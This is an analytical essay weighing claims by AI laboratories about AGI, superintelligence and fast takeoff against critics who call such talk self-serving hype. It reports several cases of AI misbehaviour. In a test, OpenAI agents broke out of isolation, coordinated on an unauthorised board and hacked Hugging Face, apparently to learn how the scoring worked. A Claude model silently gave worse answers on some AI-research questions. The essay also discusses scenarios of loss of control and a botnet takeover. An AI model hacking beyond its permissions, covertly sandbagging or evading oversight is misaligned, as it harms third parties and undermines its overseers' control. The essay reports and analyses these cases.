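# Fast takeoff or gradual progress: the dispute over whether AI laboratories overstate AGI and superintelligence

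## What a fast takeoff is, and what the laboratories have claimed

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a gradual one lasts years or decades. During 2025 and 2026, the heads of several large AI companies began to describe a takeoff as close or already under way. Critics reply that such claims help the companies raise money and shape regulation, and distract from the harms AI causes now. Others, many of them outside the companies, think the evidence makes a fast takeoff plausible. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so defining the terms resolves some of the dispute.

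### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but more precise definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The study contrasts this with two targets from a large survey of AI researchers: machines that outperform humans at every task, and the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. The survey's median dates for these two targets were 69 years apart, so a forecast of "AGI" means little unless the forecaster says which kind. In the talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoffs,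 uses the term much more narrowly, to mean AI that could fully automate AI research and development. Such a system could still be unable to do most other jobs.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, whereas a claim about takeoff concerns how fast things develop after that.

People who predict a fast takeoff usually have recursive self-improvement in mind, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. If each round makes the next one quicker, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Under a looser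 definition, it has already begun at any laboratory whose engineers use AI to write training code. Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether self-improvement has started.

### Four separate questions

The dispute over takeoff runs together at least four questions:

1. When does AGI arrive?
2. How fast does capability rise after that?
3. How fast does the economy change?
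4. Do humans keep control?

Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and then ten years of steady improvement before superintelligence has a short timeline but expects a gradual takeoff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes close to that position. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence but, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), also argued that the transformation would unfold gradually as each new capability became routine.

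AI capabilities and the economy can also change at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from its deployment and from the transformation of society, and they treat the speed of diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use) as a separate dispute from the speed of takeoff. Anthropic concedes that even if AI built its own successors, the most extreme case it considers, factories and markets would not change at once. A more intelligent system would still have to wait decades to learn the effects of using a drug for that long, and it could not hold an election before the constitution allows it.

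Faster progress makes control harder to keep, but it does not determine whether people lose it. Anthropic describes two possible futures with full self-improvement, and capabilities could grow equally fast in either. In one, the models turn out to be well-behaved enough, and skilled enough at research, to solve the remaining safety problems themselves. In the other, small faults in today's models compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

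### How to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale, though it is fast by the definition at the head of this section. A more serious problem with any such scale is that it requires a start and an end point, and there is no obvious day on which AI becomes "human-level" or "superintelligent".

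In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth, which Astral Codex Ten quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise any four-year span containing a one-year doubling would pass. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

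The test reflects Christiano's view of weaker systems. He expected AI that could greatly speed up growth to arrive some years before AI that could double the economy in a year, so the world would already look very strange before the most powerful systems existed. Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be unsettling, since 19 percent annual growth is far outside the experience of the world economy. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

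Other definitions measure the time between two levels of capability rather than growth in world output. Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes it, measures from the point when AI can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value. In the model, AI reaches 100 percent about three years later and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Some recent work measures in days. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the proposal through an existing takeoff model and reported the result in their title, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Their result doesn't depend on changes in world output.

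The same events can count as a fast takeoff under one kind of definition and a slow one under the other. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. Total output then goes from 100 to 112, to 205, to about 1,108. The AI part grows smoothly, but the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because total output doubles within one year before it has doubled over a full four years.

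The reverse is just as easy to imagine. AI might pass from human level to superintelligence in six months, while firms, regulators and builders took fifteen years to make full use of it. Output might then double over a four-year period well before it first doubled within a single year, and the takeoff would count as slow even though the capability had arrived within months. If such a system escaped human control before firms had widely adopted it, there would be no warning in the output figures.

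Christiano's test also ties takeoff speed to timelines. If the first one-year doubling starts in 2031, a slow takeoff requires output to double between the beginning of 2027 and the end of 2030, which means growth of 19 percent a year almost immediately. So a person who expects AI to transform the economy within about five years is nearly forced to predict a fast takeoff on this test, whatever they think about the technology. The laboratories' claims are mostly about capability, so I think the interval between capability levels is a better measure for them than output, though output is useful for the third question.

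### What the leaders of the laboratories have said

Several of them have used an older word, "singularity", which today may mean any of several things. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and describes it as a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control technology. In a 1993 essay, the writer Vernor Vinge expected an intellectual runaway, faster than any earlier technical revolution. Ray Kurzweil gave dates in his 2005 book, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.

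Sam Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026 (the date is from the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported his forecast in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. The two statements are consistent only if Altman's singularity begins before AI surpasses human intelligence, and Vinge and Kurzweil meant a good deal more than that by the word. The forecast could be proved wrong by 2030 if people first agree on a measure of human intelligence, but it is hard to see what could disprove the podcast remark.

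Altman had mixed the same two kinds of statement a year before. In his June 2025 blog post, he wrote, "The takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) reported that he went on to say that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Readers can check whether those predictions came true on time, though they could easily disagree about what counts as a novel insight.

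Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). This is more cautious than Altman's remark because it places the singularity in the future. But Hassabis didn't say how far away it is or how large a change it would be, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's complaint that none of these speakers has defined the term applies here too.

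Meta's leaders have preferred to talk about superintelligence. In July 2025 the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "now in sight" and cited glimpses of Meta's systems improving themselves (Jackson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further on 22 November 2026, posting that "Superintelligence is arriving." He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still examining the proof when *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) covered the post the next day.

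Besides making an announcement, Wang's post argues that an AI that can help to solve the Riemann hypothesis should soon automate AI research and begin to improve itself. His reasoning is that the hypothesis may be the most demanding intellectual problem that people have set themselves, while AI research is "much less intellectually demanding", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This assumes that the proof is correct and that an AI able to solve hard mathematical problems can also run experiments well. Wang partly concedes the second point. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that models still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" before they greatly surpass humanity in every field, and those may be slow to supply. Surpassing humanity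 in every field suggests what Wang means by superintelligence, but he gives no date for its "arriving", and he added in a follow-up that "this path is not inevitable".

On the same day, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports his post alongside Wang's. Musk's claim is about the present, so in principle one could test it now. Under the definition in this section, it conflicts with Wang's list of remaining gaps.

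Anthropic has been the most careful of the companies about its terms, though its chief executive has not always kept to them. Its document *When AI builds itself*, which Axios covered on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), defines recursive self-improvement as full autonomy and adds, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." It then warns that this could still come sooner than most institutions are ready for. The document describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI automates much of its own development while people still choose the direction and judge the results, or AI takes over the whole process. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and says the evidence suggests we are likely heading for the second. It also makes a testable forecast that, if the trend in the length of tasks that models complete holds,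 AI systems could do work in 2027 that takes a person weeks.

By contrast, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He evidently uses the term more loosely than the June definition does, to mean a loop in which AI does a growing share of the work and people do the rest. Measurements can support or undermine his claim about speed, whatever one calls the loop.

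In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. In the essay, Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm, no better aligned with human intentions, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because the forecast is about what a swarm could do, the absence of such an attack would not refute it, but tests that found models far short of the ability would count heavily against it. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk's reply, "Dario is right." Both endorsed a slower pace, which does not commit them to Amodei's forecast.

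By the end of November Amodei had returned to the stricter usage. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could become "capable of it in the ...", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic's position on full automation had therefore hardly changed since June. The June document had also said that AI was improving at an accelerating rate, and in September Amodei added that progress had sped up drastically again since about the summer. "The near future" is still too vague for the prediction to be proved wrong. Amodei had come closer to a forecast in January 2026, when *The Adolescence of Technology* put "powerful AI" as little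 as one to two years away and asked readers to picture 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. That picture is definite enough to check against events, but Amodei also allowed that such AI might be considerably further off, so its absence in 2028 would not prove him wrong.

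## The argument that takeoff talk serves the laboratories

Many of the laboratories' statements about takeoff are too vague for events to disprove, but investors, legislators and journalists act on them all the same. Critics of the companies make five separate claims about what this talk does:

1. The promise of superintelligence justifies valuations and spending that present revenue does not.
2. Warnings of extreme danger present the companies as the only safe stewards of AI, and favour rules that large firms can bear.
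3. Talk of distant catastrophe draws attention from the harms AI does now.
4. Talk of inevitability makes public choice look futile.
5. The language of "rogue AI" moves the blame for accidents from a firm's engineering to the technology.

A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. The evidence for them is uneven, though the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026 are relevant to most of them.

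### Valuations and spending

Investors usually value a company by what it earns, or can expect to earn, from products like those it already sells. A company that expects to build a machine able to do almost any intellectual work can ask investors to value it by that machine instead. If an investor sees a 5 percent chance that the company will one day be worth $20 trillion, that chance alone is worth about $1 trillion, regardless of the company's current sales.

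The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, calls this AGI's "market-boosting function". It says the companies keep presenting AGI as close so that money continues to flow into the chips and data centres their methods depend on. Its clearest example is the agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

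The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna make a similar argument about claims that machines think or feel. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they call such claims "a tactic to sell you on AI" and point to the $41.5 billion in venture deals that went to generative AI firms in 2023. They also attack the concept of general intelligence. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version of their paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genetics. The researchers removed the definition after Bender and Hanna alerted them to its history. Bender and Hanna conclude that nobody can measure general intelligence, but one paper's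 bad definition is weak support for that conclusion. A takeoff would require AI that is good at AI research, whether or not anyone had settled what general intelligence is.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why investors' excitement has lasted so long. Ordinary hype concerns a product and often ends in disappointment, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, so nobody can check the promise now and disappointment is continually postponed. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The main example is OpenAI's funding round of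 April 2025, in which the company raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion to pursue AGI, although researchers disagreed about what AGI was and whether anyone could build it.

The theory is difficult to test because Belsunces Gonçalves counts both early and late predicted dates, and both hopes and fears, as signs of deep hype. Investors would also behave in much the same way if the technology really were about to arrive.

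Anthropic's accounts are firmer evidence. On 26 October 2026 the company published its S-1, the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion and its net loss as $80.7 billion. About $72 billion of that loss is an accounting charge, so the loss does not prove the critics' claim. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the liability it had to record for them grew as the company's value rose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that revenue now exceeds the cost of computing. Anthropic therefore does not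 depend on a constant supply of new money from investors.

Anthropic's share price and future spending, however, make sense only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 21 times that annual figure. Its commitments to buy computing power come to roughly $800 billion by thezvi's count, or twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. None of the other four claims has such direct documentary evidence. Still, sales of existing models had raised revenue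 by 45 percent in that one quarter, so investors did not have to believe in superintelligence to buy the shares.

Salvaggio's own complaint is about how much outsiders can check. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had just published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evidence METR found most useful was redacted on the ground that it might help competitors. Investors trying to judge the company's central promise in the week set for the listing therefore lacked that evidence.

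Salvaggio also doubts the promise itself. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from a training method that checks the model's answers automatically and makes the kind of text that led to correct ones more likely. This works when an answer is plainly right or wrong, which a choice of research question is not. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which Kirgis and colleagues had agents tackle the questions of papers that human researchers had not yet published. The agents did the engineering but could not choose good hypotheses or see when an approach had failed. Many copies of one model also tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because it covered only two papers.

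### Safe stewards and favourable rules

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, parodies the companies' position as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". He argues that businesses have made big investments that must pay off, and that by presenting themselves as frightened guardians of the technology, they make everyone else dependent on them (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

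A laboratory that presents itself as a guardian may also want regulation, because a rule that costs a large firm money can still help it if the rule costs smaller rivals proportionally more. Suppose a licence and the required tests cost $20 million per model. That is about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026, but it could be a start-up's entire budget.

Critics often cite Altman's testimony to the United States Senate on 16 May 2023, in which he warned of the dangers of AGI and proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. Gary Marcus told the same hearing that AGI was not close. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the hearing and the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in training the largest models, as parts of one wave of publicity, but dates the letter to six days after the hearing. It came out about eight weeks before,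 so it can't have been a response to Altman's testimony. The same paper gives a better example in Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers people an identity and financial system for the world that AI is supposed to create, so he would profit from both the problem and the remedy.

A more recent case concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Citing recursive self-improvement, the company announced that the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with some questions about AI research. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that silently spoiled its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals, and the company withdrew the policy after widespread criticism. Anthropic had invoked a danger to hold back other people's work in a field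 where it was pressing ahead itself, which is close to what Kersting describes, although a company that sincerely feared the danger might have done the same.

Anthropic also makes the steward's case in its S-1. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presents the sale of its shares as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Trust in Anthropic as a steward is a commercial asset, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

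Some critics say that the laboratories abandon their stewardship as soon as it conflicts with their commercial interests. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and within days he was back and the directors who had opposed him were leaving. Anthropic loosened its own safety policy in 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead.

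Regulation can hurt these companies as well as protect them, and a company that warns the world its products are dangerous can't control which officials act on the warning. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic warning shareholders that an accident with anyone's AI could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses" that damage its business. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

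The critics also disagree about which rules the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the role of reluctant guardian requires "minimal regulation", and AI Now says the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing. If they are right, the talk of danger prevents regulation, whereas Kersting's logic implies that a large firm should welcome regulation. A company might want different things at different times, but the same speech can't be evidence for both. Lobbying records could settle this, since they would show which bills a company supported or opposed and which exemptions it asked for. The critics rely mostly on speeches and testimony, so the mechanism they propose is believable but there is little documentation for it.

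### Distant catastrophe and present harms

Kersting worries more about discrimination by the AI systems that people already use. O'Sullivan's examples are a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates and the residents of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis. Musk has warned that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but O'Sullivan writes that Musk's AI company puts 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into Boxtown's air.

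In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how harms like these get left out of the calculation. They criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. A longtermist multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including those of people not yet born. A 1 percent chance of losing 10 trillion future lives then counts as 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive. By this calculation, no injustice to living people can outweigh the possible disaster, however certain the injustice is. The 1 percent is also only an opinion, because nobody has observed a series of superintelligences and counted how many ended in disaster.

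Müller and Spielkamp add that this kind of risk costs the companies nothing, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it destroys humanity. But this leaves out accidents far short of extinction, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, which can drive away customers and attract regulators' attention.

People who make this argument also cite Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement that has spent $336 million on AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people who worry about extinction have had access to legislators, but it is weak evidence of lobbying by the laboratories because the money came from a charitable foundation.

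Access also does not show that one concern has displaced another. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on the largest models, but the order also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination. The European Union's AI Act regulates many present uses and devotes a section to the risks of the most general models. In both cases, governments worked on the two kinds of harm at once. Stronger evidence of displacement would be a legislature that dropped a protection for workers to deal with superintelligence.

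AI Now makes a narrower, more plausible version of the claim, about who counts as an expert. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents' groups have fought facial recognition in classrooms. If AGI is about to remake every workplace, the engineers who build it look like the authorities on nursing and teaching, and nurses and teachers become bystanders.

### Inevitability

AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal so vague and absolute takes priority over every other aim. If one company doesn't build it, another will, so refusing seems pointless. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from AI because humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the world should build more data centres.

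Müller and Spielkamp argue that takeoff talk turns a guess about the future into a fixed assumption. People stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to make safe a superintelligence they assume is coming. O'Sullivan says that when executives claim nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He also notes that for decades researchers have promised human-level AI within about twenty years, which is soon enough to justify investment now but distant enough to delay having to answer for the prediction.

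Promises about AI have been repeatedly pushed back before. AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly from fear of Japan, and which failed even by its own standards. But not every forecast has been pushed back. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, a date now close enough to check. AI Now also cites an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Experts did not then agree that scaling would inevitably lead to AGI, but the survey predates all the models behind the claims of 2026.

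Some of the accused, including Anthropic and Alexandr Wang, have rejected inevitability outright. But the companies do treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed, as in Kaplan's remark about competitors and Anthropic's warning to investors that it will lose if it fails to close the loop. Each company continues because it expects the others to, which gives the others a reason to continue too. The claim is weaker for collective restraint. Amodei has asked for industry-wide speed limits, which would make no sense if he thought public choice was futile. On thezvi's reading of the S-1, however, Anthropic will not slow down alone.

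### "Rogue AI" and the Hugging Face break-in

The dispute over blame centres on OpenAI's cyberattack test of July 2026, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

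Describing this as AI agents going rogue suggests a problem with the technology, and perhaps a reason to give the laboratories more money to study it. One can also describe it as OpenAI running an attack test behind inadequate barriers, which suggests a negligent company, and the usual remedies for negligence are inspection and liability.

Marcus takes the second view in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He points out that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that a physical firewall would have kept the agents in. OpenAI had also left out its ordinary classifiers, the programs that screen a model's activity for dangerous requests. Marcus calls the affair "a drill". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also read the break-in as a security failure. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further and calls it negligent. In *Superintelligence is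 a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that OpenAI took a technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will finish a navigation challenge before it crashes.

Anthropic's S-1 uses wording that these critics distrust. The company warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that they might pose existential risks if "allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". It doesn't say who would allow this, though it would usually be the company that built the system or the customer who bought it. thezvi, who does not doubt the danger, also complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice. Anthropic does accept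 some responsibility elsewhere in the filing. It admits that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The critics have the better case on blame. OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the barriers, and it took a week after the attack ended to find out that the agents were its own. But a missing firewall explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them organised an attack through a channel that nobody had set up for them. Newport's comparison with experimental cars has the same gap, since the cars would still be unable to drive safely even if their owner was at fault. Marcus grants that AI is poorly controlled, though he says this is nothing new. We can't infer much about takeoff from either reading, because breaking into a website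 is a different skill from designing a better model.

### Insincere or sincerely mistaken

The critics disagree most about whether the executives believe what they say. O'Sullivan thinks the talk is a deliberate strategy and calls the way it diverts attention "neither accidental nor benign". Marcus treats outlandish claims as a habit of the profession, almost part of the job. Newport disagrees with both. He allows that OpenAI may have wanted an impressive test result before a stock-market listing, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drives their recklessness.

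Bender and Hanna call the claims a sales tactic, but they also describe "true believers" among the investors, including Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, as seeing "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of self-improvement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to work for the companies that use them. This would fill the laboratories with believers even if nobody there had exaggerated.

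The timing of Anthropic's announcements invites suspicion. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. It knew by then that it might soon be selling shares, though the document probably took longer than three days to write. In June TheStreet proposed testing whether the document's warning was real by checking whether the language about slowing down appeared in the risk section of the final filing.

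Anthropic's IPO filing offers mixed evidence for this argument. It describes the dangers of AI, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Yet thezvi finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. The filing is not a very good test, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Still, if tales of extinction attracted investors, as some critics suppose, one would expect Anthropic to have made more of extinction in the document it wrote for them.

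Most of the argument that takeoff talk serves the laboratories holds whether their predictions are sincere or cynical. A sincere prediction of superintelligence can raise as much money as a cynical one, perhaps more, and it takes up just as much of a legislator's time. Belsunces Gonçalves compares the shared belief in AGI to a faith that keeps investment coming whether or not any particular executive holds it.

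The appropriate response depends on whether executives believe what they say. If they are knowingly making false claims, the law against misleading investors is a remedy, and they might say something different under oath, whereas sincere executives would repeat their claims. Newport, who thinks they are sincere, concludes that the companies cannot reform themselves and that someone outside them has to intervene.

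## What a speaker's interest does and does not show

Executives who predict a takeoff gain if people believe them, but that does not make the prediction false. A surgeon earns money from operations, and a patient may still need the one she recommends. But the fee affects how much the patient can learn from the recommendation alone. If the surgeon recommends an operation to nearly everyone, she would probably have recommended this one even if the patient did not need it.

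### How much to discount a claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show how much to discount an interested speaker's claim. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fast takeoff is coming, and an executive then announces that one is. The listener thinks the executive would be 90 percent likely to say this if it were true and 60 percent likely if it were false, since the announcement helps to raise money either way. In 100 such cases, a takeoff is coming in 20, and the executive announces it in 18 of those. The executive also announces one in 48 of the 80 cases where none is coming. So 18 of the 66 announcements are true, and the listener's belief should rise from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

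If a speaker with nothing to gain had only a 0.1 probability of announcing a takeoff when none was coming, there would be 8 false announcements instead of 48. Then 18 of the 26 announcements would be true, and belief should rise to about 69 percent. In general, the new odds equal the prior odds, here 1 to 4, multiplied by the ratio of the probability of an announcement when a takeoff is coming to its probability when one isn't. That ratio is 1.5 for the executive and 9 for the disinterested speaker.

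If the executive is equally likely to announce a takeoff whether or not one is coming, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 20 percent. Belief falls below 20 percent only if the executive is more likely to announce a takeoff when none is coming, which is an odd assumption. So a critic who thinks a takeoff improbable needs a reason other than the laboratories' interest in predicting one.

The online essay *AGI Hype* makes the argument from interest with a table of four outcomes. Policy can address AGI or narrow AI (tools for well-defined tasks), and AGI either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, the effect on the industry is unclear under either policy. If it never arrives, rules for narrow AI will have restricted the companies' real business, while rules for AGI will have had little effect on it. A company unsure whether AGI is coming would therefore prefer legislators to focus on AGI. This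 assumes that AGI rules would be loose in practice, which the essay attributes to governments' fear of losing an arms race. However, compulsory tests for the largest models would affect products already on sale.

The essay concedes that nobody can prove what executives intend. One commenter replied that they would still think AGI was imminent even if dishonest people had an incentive to predict it. The essay's author answered that policy should rest on research from across the field, not on the industry's word. The two disagree less than they seem to, because discounting Altman's testimony doesn't affect a forecast that never relied on it.

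### Speakers with less to gain

The idea of a takeoff is older than the companies. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all wrote about it before DeepMind was founded in 2010. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. So the companies did not invent the idea to sell shares, though they could still have adopted it because it was useful to them. The idea's age is also not evidence for or against it.

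Altman's later statements don't fit the idea that warnings about AI are mainly a way to raise money, since one would then expect more warnings as the sums grew. In November 2023, when OpenAI was far larger, he told an interviewer that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A critic could reply that he dropped the subject once governments began to take it seriously.

Employees who leave a company can have less to gain from what they say about it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees must stay six months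 before their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares around the time the company went public.

Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, but he has suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity. He did gain an audience. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post has been viewed more than 125 million times.

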